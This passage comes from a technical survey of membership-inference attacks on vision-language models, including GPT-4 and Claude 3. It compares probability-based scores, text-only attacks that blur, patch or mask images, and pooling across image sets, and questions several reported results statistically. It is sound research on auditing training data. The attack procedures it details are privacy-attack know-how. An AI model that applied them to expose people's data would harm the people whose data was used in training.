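Li and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.815 on GPT-4 and listed it among their main contributions. Li, Lu and colleagues later tested many of the same scores on a model they also call GPT-4, as baselines for their own attack, which uses only the generated text. Of the 13 probability-based scores they tried, 12 had AUCs below 0.5.

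The two headline figures come from different test sets. The 0.815 is for the DALL-E set, where GPT-4 described real web images and DALL-E 2's imitations of them. The later study used the Flickr set, on which the earlier one had found much less:

| Score | GPT-4 Vision Preview, DALL-E set, top 5 | GPT-4 Vision Preview, Flickr set, top 5 | Later "GPT-4", Flickr set, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRényi-100%, order 0.5 | 0.815 | 0.605 | 0.306 |
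| MaxRényi-10%, order 0.5 | 0.749 | 0.604 | 0.362 |
| MaxRényi-0%, order 0.5 | 0.697 | 0.571 | 0.375 |
| Perplexity | 0.781 | 0.583 | 0.358 |
| Gap between the top two probabilities | 0.516 | 0.486 | 0.616 |

(The perplexity figures for Vision Preview are those for MaxRényi-100% at infinite order, which ranks the images identically when the model always writes its most likely token.)

The fair comparison is therefore between 0.605 and 0.306. Each figure comes from 200 images and has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

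The studies probably tested different models. The earlier one used the API model "GPT-4-vision-preview". The later one lists its GPT-4 as released in May 2024 with a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, which fits GPT-4o, although the paper never uses that name. The two models may have had different training data, and they could certainly have described photographs differently. The number of visible tokens also rose from 5 to 20, and the length limit on the descriptions changed from 64 words to 70 tokens.

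The guessed tail did not push the later study's figure below 0.5. That study also spread the missing probability evenly over an assumed vocabulary of 32,000, but perplexity, which needs only the probability of the token the model wrote, fell below 0.5 too, at 0.358. In the earlier study, the choice of order made little difference on the DALL-E set, where MaxRényi-100% ranged from 0.781 at infinite order, where the tail has no effect, to 0.815 at order 0.5, where it has the most. The guess may have lowered the later figure from around 0.36 to 0.31.

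The labels are also uncertain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4 trained on these images. Both studies count a photograph as a member if open models trained on it or if it was public early enough. Li and colleagues write that Vision Preview "likely does not see the member data" in either set. They presumably meant the non-member data, but if the sentence is correct as printed, the 0.815 cannot be measuring membership.

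### Scores with the wrong sign

An AUC of 0.306 is further from chance than 0.605. It means the attack ranked a random member below a random non-member about 69% of the time. The later GPT-4's descriptions had higher entropy for the old Flickr photographs than for the new ones. An attacker who knew this could reverse the rule, classify high-entropy images as members, and get an AUC of 0.694.

An attacker who followed the published rule would have done worse than by guessing at random. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, MaxRényi-100% flagged six of the 200 images as members, and five of those were non-members.

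An attacker needs labelled examples from the target model to find the right sign, but doesn't have them. New photographs can serve as known non-members, but their scores alone don't show whether members score higher or lower. Practising on an open model doesn't establish the sign either, because in the later study the same score had the expected sign on LLaVA-1.5 and the opposite sign on GPT-4.

The sign can even change within one model. When Li and colleagues computed LLaVA's perplexity on the Flickr set, the description gave an AUC of 0.667 and the instruction gave 0.378. They suggest that after an image from its training data, the model assigns so much probability to starting the description that it assigns less to the rest of the instruction, "this image in detail". Because the two signals have opposite signs, pooling the two parts reduced the AUC to 0.559.

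### Attacks that need an answer supplied by the attacker

Several newer attacks use a model's token probabilities for a question and answer that the attacker already has. They suit someone checking whether the model was trained on a benchmark or a captioned collection. As published, none of them works on the current closed APIs.

*Lost in Modality* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen, 2025) applied six membership-inference scores designed for text to four open models, with full access to their logits. Membership was unusually clear because the models' developers had reported training on ScienceQA, a collection of illustrated science questions. The ScienceQA training questions served as members and the test questions as non-members.

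Every AUC fell between 0.473 and 0.530, with or without the image. Either the scores detect almost nothing when the two groups are alike, or the models had also seen some of the test questions, which Tong and colleagues consider possible.

Tong and colleagues then replaced the non-members with questions from AI2D, a set of science diagrams that the developers had not reported using. This time the scores changed, and adding the image had a large effect. The AUC of Min-K% fell from 0.715 without the image to 0.409 with it on DeepSeek-VL, and from 0.501 to 0.286 on InternVL-1.5. An AUC of 0.286 is much further from chance (0.5) than 0.501, so on InternVL-1.5 the image made the two groups easier to tell apart, with their ranking reversed, although Tong and colleagues describe it as masking the membership signal. The scores may well have been separating the datasets rather than members from non-members,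 since AI2D's diagrams are a different kind of picture.

Better results come from studies in which the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves. Zheng, Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Tracing Training Footprints*, start from the problem that a word can be likely for two reasons: the model memorised the answer, or the picture makes the word obvious. Their method adds a little random noise $\epsilon$ to the image $v$, subtracts the same noise in a second copy, and measures how far the log-probability of each answer token drops on average:

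$$\delta_i = \log P(y_i \mid v) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log P(y_i \mid v+\epsilon) + \log P(y_i \mid v-\epsilon)\right]$$

Each probability here also depends on the question and the earlier answer tokens. The score is an average of the original log-probabilities, weighted towards the tokens that dropped most:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \log P(y_i \mid v), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\delta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\delta_j}}$$

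A token whose log-probability falls by 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one whose log-probability stays the same. The reasoning is that a little noise disrupts memorised predictions but not predictions the model could make for any similar picture.

Zheng and colleagues split three datasets at random and mixed one half of each into the tuning data of LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, so members and non-members differed only in whether the models had trained on them. The attack's AUC was between 0.703 and 0.781, compared with 0.651 to 0.725 for the plain loss. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 13% to 16% of members. This is good evidence that the attack can detect data from a model's most recent stage of training.

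They call their setting "black-box", but the attacker must read the probability of every token in a fixed answer for three versions of the image. GPT-6.1 Terra returns probabilities only for answers it generates, so an attacker cannot get these probabilities from it.

*FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) makes 24 altered versions of each item's text by masking, deleting, duplicating or swapping words, and records how the model's loss changes. It then trains a small neural network on these changes and on numerical representations of how far each alteration moved the meaning. The network's training examples come from two copies of a model, one fine-tuned on the data and one not.

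The attack network reached an AUC of at least 0.96 when tested on the same image model it was trained on. It often transferred to other models too, though the AUC fell as low as 0.658 when a network trained on a Qwen model was tested on a Gemma model. This transfer is useful to an attacker who cannot fine-tune the target.

The comparison is between a model tuned on a dataset and one that was not, so the network may be partly detecting familiarity with the dataset's style of question rather than with the item. All the tuning used small add-on modules on open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to pretraining. Emelyanov and colleagues assume access to the full loss. They plan to support APIs that return only the top few probabilities, partly by building on the recovery method of Finlayson and colleagues, but do not address text-only access.

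None of these three studies tested a closed model. Zheng and colleagues explain that researchers cannot accurately measure how well a method works on commercial models while the training data is secret. They add that the field assumes methods that do better on open models will also do better on closed ones. The reversed scores on GPT-4 are a reason to doubt that assumption.

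## Attacks that use only the generated text

Most of the leading closed models don't return token probabilities, so an attacker has to work from the generated text. In principle, the attacker could estimate the probabilities by repeating a request many times and counting how often each word appears, since a word with a probability of 1% appears in about one run in a hundred.

### The cost of counting

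If a word has a probability of $p$ and the attacker repeats the request $n$ times, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of $p$, is

$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

An attacker who sees only the generated text needs about 9,900 requests to measure a word's probability of 0.01 to within 10%. After 1,000 requests, the error is still 31%. An API that returns log probabilities gives this probability in one request, if the word is among those it lists.

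Counting how often a whole description appears does not work, because any particular description is too rare. If a description has 70 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, its probability is $0.8^{70}$, or about once in six million runs. If training on the image raised each token's probability to 0.81, the description would be 2.4 times as likely, a large effect by the standards of membership inference, but it would still appear only once in 2.5 million runs. An attacker with a few thousand samples would not expect to see it in either case.

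Text-only attacks therefore replace the probability with a quantity that an attacker can measure in a few requests. Each replacement depends on an assumption about how memorizing an image affects the model's text, and the results are reliable only to the extent that the assumption holds.

### A substitute for probability in text models

The problem is simpler for text models. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested an older text-only attack. The attacker gives the model the opening of a passage and three slightly altered versions of it, then checks how closely the model's continuations match the real one. If the model has learned the passage, its continuations should still match closely when the opening changes slightly.

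He et al. altered the openings by swapping neighbouring words, replacing words, and translating the text into another language and back. On Pythia-6.9B, an open model, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.51, which is chance. They suggest that a model is barely more robust on members than on non-members because each text appears only once or a few times in pretraining, and that changing whole words is too crude to detect such a small difference. The same kind of attack works well on fine-tuning data.

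The PETAL attack estimates the probabilities of a passage's tokens one at a time. Suppose the passage contains "the heron stood in the reeds". The attacker sends "the heron stood in the", and the model continues with "water". PETAL measures how close "water" is in meaning to the true word, "reeds", and treats a close match as a sign that "reeds" was fairly likely. To convert similarities into probabilities, the attacker first runs the same procedure on an open model, where the real probabilities are visible, and fits a straight line relating the two. The attacker then uses the converted values to estimate the perplexity of the whole passage, and a low value counts as evidence that the passage was in the training data.

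PETAL worked about as well as an attack that uses the real probabilities. On a set of Wikipedia passages, PETAL and true perplexity both had an AUC of 0.64. At a false-positive rate of 1%, PETAL caught 4.9% of members, compared with 6.2% for true perplexity. The members in that set are older than the non-members, so these figures may partly reflect the passages' dates rather than membership.

PETAL is harder to use on a closed multimodal model. It needs one request per token, so a 128-token passage takes more than a hundred requests. It also needs a model that will continue from where the attacker's text stops, and the leading APIs no longer let users write the start of the model's answer. PETAL works only on text, so attacks on images need other substitutes for token probabilities.

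### Altering the image and comparing descriptions

*Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called ICIMIA. In its text-only version, the attacker asks the model to describe an image, blurs the image, and asks again. The attacker then uses a text-embedding model to turn the two descriptions into vectors and measures how similar they are. Wu and colleagues assume that a model can still recognise a training image after some damage, so the two descriptions should be more similar for members of the training set than for non-members.

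The attack needs only two queries and one outside model. On LLaVA-1.5 and the Flickr photographs described in the previous section, it reached an AUC of 0.652 and identified 13.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. Wu and colleagues did not test a closed model.

How much a description changes also depends on what the damage does to the picture. Li and colleagues print several captions of one photograph of a truck. The clean image and a JPEG-compressed copy got the same caption, an orange truck parked on a dirt road. The caption for the copy with added snow described a red truck, and the caption for the motion-blurred copy described a truck "driving down a dirt road". A model could reasonably describe a blurred truck that way whether or not it had seen the photograph before. A large, plain subject stays recognizable when blurred better than a small or cluttered one, so if the members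 in a test set have plainer subjects, ICIMIA will score them higher for that reason alone.

Another version of the attack gives some grounds for this worry. It skips the descriptions and compares the vision encoder's vectors for the clean and the blurred image. On LLaVA-1.5, this comparison showed the same difference between members and non-members. LLaVA's training cannot have caused the difference in these vectors, because the encoder is a copy of CLIP that the training left unchanged. Some of the photographs may have been in CLIP's own training data, or the two groups of photographs may just differ.

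*DistractMIA* adds something to the image instead of damaging it. The attacker pastes in a small patch with a known subject, on the assumption that the model will hold on to the original content of a familiar image but drift towards the patch in an unfamiliar one. The attacker collects five descriptions of the original and five of the altered image, and computes for each set

$$G = 0.7\,S - 0.3\,M$$

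Here $S$ is the average overlap in wording between pairs of descriptions, and $M$ is the share of descriptions that mention the patch. The membership score is $G$ for the altered image minus $G$ for the original. If the overlap falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and two of the five new descriptions mention the patch, the score is 0.23 − 0.42, or −0.19. If the overlap falls only to 0.58 and none of them mention the patch, the score is about −0.01, which suggests membership.

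Subtracting the original image's score partly fixes the problem with ICIMIA, because an image no longer scores high merely for having consistent descriptions. On the Flickr set, the AUC for single images was between 0.643 and 0.711 on three open models. On medical images, it was 0.692 with LLaVA-Med, a biomedical model.

The attacker first has to tune the patch. *DistractMIA* uses 50 known members and 50 known non-members to choose the patch's subject, size and position, with about 500 queries for each design tried, but the owner of a closed model does not publish a list of members. The search will also favor any patch that separates the two groups, even if they differ for reasons other than membership. An analysis of the open models found that their attention shifted towards the patch more for non-members, which explains how the descriptions changed but not why the two groups reacted differently.

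### Hiding part of the image

A model that has memorised a photograph may know details that nobody could work out from the rest of the picture. If something on a table is hidden, a cup, a plate and a bowl are all reasonable guesses, and a model that reliably picks the right one may be remembering. Yin, Yang and colleagues built an attack called KCMP on this idea in *Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for LVLMs via Prior Knowledge-Calibrated Memory Probing*. It has four steps:

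1. A segmentation model, SAM, finds the main objects in the image.
2. For each object, the attacker prepares two multiple-choice questions. In one, a black patch covers the object, and the options are its name and several plausible alternatives. In the other, the picture is grey with a box around the object, and the options are colours. GPT-4o identifies the true answers and supplies the false ones.
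3. The attacker discards questions that general knowledge could answer. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reads a text description of the masked picture and rates how plausible each false option is. CLIP rates how central the object is to the image. The attacker keeps the questions with the highest combined ratings.
4. The target model answers each remaining question four times. The membership score is the share of correct answers.

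With about four questions per image, this takes roughly 17 queries to the target, plus the work by the four outside models. At the prices Yin and colleagues list, the 17 queries cost about one cent on Claude 3.7. They report this as the cost of testing 1,000 images, but at their own price per question it covers only one image.

The results on single images are weak. On the Flickr set, the AUC was 0.598 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.573 for LLaMA Adapter v2 and 0.544 for MiniGPT-4. With 300 members and 300 non-members, the standard error is about 0.024, so the MiniGPT-4 figure is barely distinguishable from chance. When *DistractMIA* reran KCMP on LLaVA-1.5, the AUC was 0.532. Yin and colleagues also pooled the scores of many images and got much higher figures, which the next section covers.

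The paper's supporting experiments show where the small signal comes from. Questions about the color of a particular object gave AUCs of 0.530 to 0.569, while questions about the overall color of the image gave 0.477 to 0.511. Asking each question once instead of four times lowered the LLaVA AUC from 0.598 to 0.548. A simpler version of the attack, which used a small open model to write the questions and omitted the CLIP ranking and the o1 filter, reached 0.565, so the filtering contributes only a little.

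The filter can also miss guessable answers, because it tests whether someone could guess the answer from a written description of the masked picture, while the target model receives the picture itself. The size of the patch is a clue, and so is a shadow or a hand reaching towards it. In the grey version, the shade of an object rules out some colours, since yellow comes out lighter than navy. *DistractMIA* similarly objects that a correct answer may come from leftover visual cues, the surroundings or general knowledge. Current closed models also reason better than o1, which dates from 2024, and may work out answers that o1 would have rated unguessable.

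The attack works even less well on pictures without clear objects, such as medical scans and documents, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge.

### KCMP on matched photographs

Yin and colleagues also ran a test that addresses some of these objections. They used the Describe Anything Model (DAM), an open model that describes marked parts of an image and has published training data. They took 200 photographs from DAM's training data and 200 that were not in it, all from the annotated image collection COCOStuff. If the two groups are alike, leftover clues should help the model equally on both, so any difference should come from memorization.

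KCMP's AUC was 0.584, with a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference is probably real. The scores that use probabilities did better:

| Score | What it reads | AUC on DAM |
|---|---|---|
| Min-K% | Probabilities of the instruction's tokens | 0.743 |
| Perplexity | Probabilities of the instruction's tokens | 0.702 |
| Min-K% | Probabilities of the description's tokens | 0.674 |
| Perplexity | Probabilities of the description's tokens | 0.645 |
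| KCMP | Text only | 0.584 |

Closed APIs hide the instruction's probabilities, so the fairer comparison is with 0.674. By that comparison, losing the probabilities roughly halves the advantage over guessing.

Yin and colleagues then sorted the questions by region. DAM answered best about regions that its developers had annotated for training, less well about other regions of the training photographs, and worst about photographs outside its training data, as it would if it had memorized training data. Part of the gap between annotated and other regions may instead arise because annotators tend to mark clear, complete objects, which are easier to guess. DAM is also a favorable target because its developers trained it on detailed descriptions of individual regions, while a general-purpose model may have been trained on the same photograph with one short caption.

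### KCMP on closed models

In an appendix, Yin and colleagues report results for three commercial models. They treated 100 photographs uploaded to Flickr before 1 July 2024 as members and 100 later ones as non-members. The AUC was 0.566 on GPT-4o-mini, 0.572 on Gemini 1.5 and 0.561 on Claude 3.

The paper concludes that KCMP detects membership in all three tests. But with 200 images, the standard error is about 0.04, so each figure is less than two standard errors from chance. The tests also used the same photographs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across independent samples would be.

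The labels are doubtful too. The researchers list knowledge cutoffs of August 2023 for Claude 3, October 2023 for GPT-4o-mini and early 2024 for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, so the model's training data cannot include a photograph uploaded that May, but the photograph would still count as a member in this study. The researchers only presume that the older photographs are members, as in the GPT-4 studies.

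KCMP's prompts tell the target model that it has seen the image in its training data and ask for the original content. This wording may matter on closed models because a model may accept the claim, dispute it or decline to answer, and the attack scores only the multiple-choice answers.

### Using the most likely output

*LOMIA* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proposes three attacks that need only the model's top-1 prediction, the output it ranks as most likely. All three assume that when a model has memorised an image, the text it generates fits the image more closely and has lower perplexity. Liu and colleagues report that the attacks beat adapted versions of earlier text-only attacks and compete with the best probability-based ones on three open models and GPT-4o.

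An attack may not need to be very accurate to compete with probability scores on GPT-4o, since most of those scores did worse than chance in one of the GPT-4 studies discussed in the previous section.

Both signals that Liu and colleagues use can arise without memorization, since a plain photo tends to get an accurate and predictable caption. Perplexity is also harder to measure when the API hides probabilities. If an attacker estimates it with a second model, as PETAL partly does, the estimate also reflects how predictable the sentence is under that model.

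An attacker also needs to get the top-1 output. On an open model, the attacker can do this by always choosing the most likely token. Callers can no longer set the temperature on the leading closed models, so each call returns one random sample, which may differ from the top-1 output.

### Measuring how well a caption fits

Li, Lu and colleagues use the fit between caption and image as the whole attack, which they call CSA-MIA. The attacker asks the target to describe the image "as accurately and specifically as possible". CLIP then converts the image $x$ and the description $t$ into vectors in a shared space, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

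$$\text{score} = \frac{\Phi_{\text{img}}(x) \cdot \Phi_{\text{txt}}(t)}{\lVert \Phi_{\text{img}}(x) \rVert \, \lVert \Phi_{\text{txt}}(t) \rVert}$$

A higher score means a closer match and counts as evidence of membership. The attack takes one query, and CLIP is free to download.

The assumption is that models describe training images accurately and in detail, and make more mistakes on other images. One example in the paper is a non-member photograph of a toy tractor on a backyard path. LLaVA-1.5 mistook the toy for a real tractor on a snowy road and called its front loader a plow.

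The reported results are the best of any text-only attack on single images:

| Model | Test images | AUC | Members caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 600 | 0.821 | 33.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Larger "10k" Flickr set | 0.760 | 21.3% |
| GPT-4 | 200 | 0.736 | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 200 | 0.738 | 27% |

On each closed model, the attack correctly flagged 27 of 100 members and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 non-members. At those rates, if one candidate in a hundred were a member, about 5% of the flagged candidates would be members.

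The method for choosing a threshold makes this worse. Li, Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the average score of about 60 images that the model cannot have trained on, so roughly half of all non-members will score above it. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack caught 90% of members but also flagged about 51% of non-members. An attacker who wants few false positives could set the threshold above all but three of the 60 reference scores, which should give a false-positive rate near 5%, but the attack would then catch only about a third of members.

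The reference images also have to resemble the images being tested. In the experiments, they came from the non-member half of the same Flickr set. Li, Lu and colleagues suggest that synthetic or newly released images would also work, but if CLIP gives AI-generated images systematically higher or lower scores than ordinary photographs, the threshold will be wrong.

### Where CSA-MIA's signal comes from

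On LLaVA-1.5 and the Flickr set, CSA-MIA beat all 13 probability-based scores, the best of which reached 0.723. This is surprising because CSA-MIA has less access to the model. Its extra information comes from the image and CLIP, and neither depends on whether the target model trained on that image.

CLIP matches some images to text more easily than others. A photograph with one clear subject tends to score higher with any decent caption than an odd or cluttered scene does. The toy tractor may have scored badly because toys that look like real vehicles are hard to describe. CLIP may also have trained on some of the member photographs, which had been on the web for years. In that case it could match them to their captions unusually well, and the attack would partly be detecting CLIP's training data.

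This explanation fits several of the results at least as well as memorization does. The AUCs on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku were almost identical, although different companies trained these models on different data. Replacing CLIP with any of three similar encoders changed the AUC on LLaVA-1.5 by no more than 0.014, so the signal does not depend on one particular encoder, but the same images may well be easy for all of them.

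The AUC also stayed above 0.7 when Li, Lu and colleagues blurred the images heavily, added noise or compressed them to JPEG quality 10. It fell sharply only when they cropped away 90% of the picture. They explain that the other changes leave the overall scene intact. This makes the attack practical for a photographer who has only a poor copy, and it should still work after an API resizes the image. But if the score depends mainly on the overall scene, it probably also depends on how typical that scene is.

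One piece of evidence suggests that the signal comes from the target's own training. The signal was stronger when developers had trained more of the model's parameters. It reached 0.821 for LLaVA-1.5, whose developers trained both the projector and the language model, and 0.773 for MiniGPT-4, whose developers trained only the projector. LLaMA Adapter v2 doesn't fit this pattern well, because its developers trained only a small share of its parameters and it still reached 0.812. The three models also write different captions, which could change the scores even if the models memorized their training data equally.

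A simple control would help settle the question. Researchers could have people, or a model not trained on the photographs, caption the same images, and then compute the same CLIP scores. If members still scored higher, the difference could not come from the target model.

### Easy images

An image's own attributes can obscure the trace that training leaves, and this affects every attack in this section to some degree. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives it as one reason why membership inference on a single image is so hard.

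A simple model shows how large the problem is. Suppose that scores vary from image to image along a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that training on an image raises its score by $\delta$. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. KCMP's AUC of 0.584 on DAM corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 0.3$\sigma$. A member whose picture is one standard deviation harder than average would end up at −0.7$\sigma$, below about three-quarters of the non-members. An easy non-member would outscore most members.

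The Flickr set does nothing to keep easy images out of one group, so it helps to compare it with the DALL-E set, where the two groups have similar content. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5:

| Attack | Queries per image | Outside models | AUC, Flickr set | AUC, DALL-E set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICIMIA | 2 | Text-embedding model | 0.652 | Did not work |
| KCMP | About 17 | SAM, GPT-4o, o1, CLIP | 0.598 (0.532 in the rerun) | 0.565 (0.501 in the rerun) |
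| DistractMIA | 10, after tuning | None | 0.671 | 0.582 |
| CSA-MIA | 1 | CLIP | 0.821 | Not tested |

All the attacks with results on both sets did worse when the content matched, as expected if part of their success on the Flickr photographs came from differences in content. But the DALL-E set has its own bias, because generated pictures often have one clean, central subject. This could make the non-members easier to describe and hide a real effect of training. A later section covers whether test sets like these can measure membership at all.

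An attacker can try to correct for how easy an image is by running the same attack on a second model that did not train on it and subtracting that model's score. KCMP's o1 filter is a rough attempt at this, and DistractMIA's comparison with the unaltered image removes a related source of variation. A full correction needs a second model of similar ability whose training data is public. Few such models exist, and all of them may have trained on a well-known photograph.

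Correcting for how hard each passage is can make a large difference to attacks on text models. In tests by He and colleagues, plain perplexity separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.64. An attack that made this correction by subtracting a second model's perplexity from the target's had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. The second model may have trained on the same passages, in which case the subtraction cancelled a real signal. Otherwise, plain perplexity had mostly been measuring which passages were easy.

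## Attacks that pool evidence over many images

When an attacker tests a single image, its difficulty can hide the effect of training. A large collection contains both easy and hard images, so averaging their scores partly cancels these differences while preserving any effect of training. This helps people with many items that a developer probably included or excluded as a group, such as a photographer with a portfolio on one website, a patient with years of scans in one hospital archive, or the owner of a dataset.

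### The pooling rule

In the bell-curve model from the previous section, the scores of individual images have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and training on an image raises its score by $\delta$. If the attacker averages the scores of $K$ independent images, the average is still $\delta$ higher for members, but its standard deviation shrinks to $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$. The AUC for sets of $K$ images is therefore

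$$\text{AUC}_K = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{K}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\sqrt{K}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the same function as before and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, which turns a probability back into $z$.

Yin and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 on the Flickr photographs follow this rule closely. KCMP, their text-only attack, hides parts of an image and asks the model about them. The other two scores need the token probabilities of the model's description.

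| Score | AUC, 1 image | 10 images, by the rule | 10 images, reported | 30 images, by the rule | 30 images, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KCMP | 0.598 | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.913 | 0.942 |
| Perplexity | 0.667 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Min-K% | 0.669 | 0.917 | 0.930 | 0.992 | 0.992 |

(In their text, Yin and colleagues call 0.794 an average over models. Their table shows that it is the figure for LLaVA alone, and that the average over three models is 0.695.)

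The pooled figures come from regrouping the scores of the same 600 images, so they add no new evidence about whether the attack works. Pooling also magnifies any disagreement between single-image results. When *DistractMIA* reran KCMP on LLaVA, the AUC for one image was 0.532 instead of 0.598, and the AUC for 30 images was 0.639 instead of 0.942.

The same uncertainty affects KCMP's results on closed models, where the AUC for one image was about 0.57 with a standard error of 0.04. If the true value is 0.57, pooling 100 photographs would give an AUC of 0.96. If it is 0.53, the pooled AUC would be 0.77, and if it is 0.50, pooling would not help.

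The rule also gives the collection size an attacker needs. The last column below uses the first section's standard of 95% precision. It assumes that one collection in a hundred is in the training data and that the test detects 40% of those.

| AUC for one image | Images needed for an AUC of 0.95 | Images needed for 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 4,300 | 8,500 |
| 0.55 | 170 | 340 |
| 0.60 | 42 | 83 |
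| 0.70 | 10 | 20 |

These numbers are too high for a real photographer, because the rule assumes independent scores. If 5% of the variance in scores came from something all of one photographer's pictures share, such as plain backgrounds, averaging more of her pictures would not remove it. Starting from KCMP's 0.598, the AUC would be 0.81 at 30 images instead of 0.91, and it would never exceed 0.87. A patient's chest X-rays resemble one another even more. Experiments that draw their sets at random from a mixed collection avoid this problem, so they probably overstate how well pooling works for one person's images.

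### Four attackers and the effect of temperature

Hu and colleagues designed their attacks for sets of images from the start. They compare the model's answer to a question about an image with the reference answer in the tuning data and examine how the similarity changes with temperature.

Their worked example follows the probability of the correct next token. At a low temperature, this probability is 0.93 if the model trained on the item, because the token's raw score is far ahead of the others. If the model did not train on the item, several tokens have similar scores, and the correct one gets only 0.29. A high temperature flattens both distributions, lowering the probabilities to 0.17 and 0.13. The drop is 0.76 for the member and only 0.16 for the non-member, so answers about members should drift from the reference answers faster as the temperature rises.

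Hu and colleagues found this pattern on average across 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, but the two groups overlapped too much to classify single items. A word that the picture makes obvious could also produce the pattern, even if the model was never trained on the item.

The four attackers have progressively less to work with:

- The shadow-model attacker has a dataset like the developer's and trains a substitute model on part of it. They question the substitute about sets of members and sets of non-members at 8 or 16 temperatures, and record the mean and variance of the similarity scores at each one. A small classifier learns to tell the two kinds of set apart from these numbers, and the attacker then applies it to the target.
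- The reference attacker has no substitute model but does have some items that the target cannot have seen, such as ones published after its release. They ask about each item once, and a z-test (a standard test for a difference between two averages) checks whether the suspected items get answers closer to the reference answers than the unseen items do.
- The target-only attacker has just the suspected items, with their questions and reference answers. They ask every question at a temperature of 0.1 and again at 1.6, and treat a large drop in similarity as evidence of membership.
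- The image-only attacker has no text. They ask for about ten descriptions of each image and measure how closely the descriptions resemble one another, on the assumption that a model describes its training images more consistently.

On LLaVA, the shadow-model attack had an accuracy above 0.8 with sets of five items and about 0.9 with sets of ten, though the paper's abstract gives the five-item result as an AUC. Pooling explains only part of this, because the single-item AUC of 0.567 came from one similarity measure, and averaging five scores from that measure would give an accuracy of about 61%. The attack also used many temperatures, and it worked best with a measure that counts shared word pairs, which reflects which synonyms the model uses.

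The type of question made a large difference too. The headline figures are for questions that require reasoning about the image. With sets of 20 items, the reference attack's success rate was 93% on those questions but only 72% on detailed descriptions, which are closer to what a photographer could ask for. Hu and colleagues suggest that descriptions are harder to use because a capable model's description will resemble the reference answer whether or not the model trained on the image.

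The attacks were weaker on MiniGPT-4, whose developers trained only the projector. The shadow-model attack needed sets of 40 items to reach 88.5% accuracy, which fell to 80.9% when the attacker's dataset was a quarter the size of the developer's.

All these results concern instruction-tuning data, not pretraining data, in models that the researchers trained themselves. An outsider cannot run the shadow-model attack on a closed model, or the target-only attack on most of the leading ones. The reference attack needs only text from the API, but the attacker must also have the answers that the developer trained on. The owner of a copied tuning dataset has those answers. A photographer normally has only the pictures and so can use only the image-only attack.

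### Reruns of the image-only attack

Three other groups have rerun the image-only attack, mostly with poor results. The table gives their figures for the version that measures overlap in wording.

| Rerun by | Target and test images | AUC, 1 image | AUC, 30 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Average of three open models, Flickr | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| *DistractMIA* | Average of three open models, Flickr | 0.516 | 0.556 |
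| *DistractMIA* | LLaVA-Med, medical images | 0.486 | 0.428 |
| Li, Lu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, Flickr | 0.587 | Not tested |
| Li, Lu and colleagues | LLaMA Adapter v2, larger Flickr sets | 0.386 to 0.388 | Not tested |
| Li, Lu and colleagues | GPT-4, Flickr | 0.658 | Not tested |
| Li, Lu and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku, Flickr | 0.668 | Not tested |

The two closed models have the highest AUCs, and by the pooling rule ten images would raise GPT-4's to about 0.90. But Li, Lu and colleagues report that, at a false-positive rate of 5%, the attack identified only 9% of members on GPT-4 and 6% on Claude 3 Haiku. The photographs' dates may also partly explain the higher AUCs.

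On LLaMA Adapter v2, the attack does worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.386, and pooling would lower it further. With sets of 30 images, the AUC would fall to about 0.06, so the attack would rank a member set below a non-member set about 94% of the time.

*DistractMIA*'s own attack performed much better on pooled evidence, though it relied on known members to choose its patch. On LLaVA-1.5, its AUC for sets of 30 images was 0.989 on the Flickr photographs and 0.891 on the DALL-E dataset.

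### Dataset inference

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, turned pooling into a formal test for text models. Their running example is a writer who suspects that a company trained on her published books and who still has unpublished drafts. The test has four steps:

1. The writer supplies passages from the books (the suspect set) and from the drafts (the validation set). An arbiter splits each set into two halves, A and B.
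2. The arbiter runs 52 membership scores, such as perplexity and Min-K%, on the A halves.
3. A linear model learns from the A halves which scores separate the two sets. This step matters because a score that works on one kind of text often fails on another.
4. The arbiter applies the linear model to the B halves and runs a t-test on the results. A small p-value means that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance if the company had not trained on the books.

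Maini and colleagues tested the method on the Pythia models, whose developers published both the training data and a held-out portion from the same sources. With 1,000 passages per set, the method detected the training data in all 20 subsets of the corpus, and about 100 passages were enough for more than half of them. It produced no false positives when both sets came from the held-out portion. Maini and colleagues counted any p-value below 0.1 as a detection, which is lenient for an accusation, since about one in ten datasets not used in training would fall below that threshold by chance.

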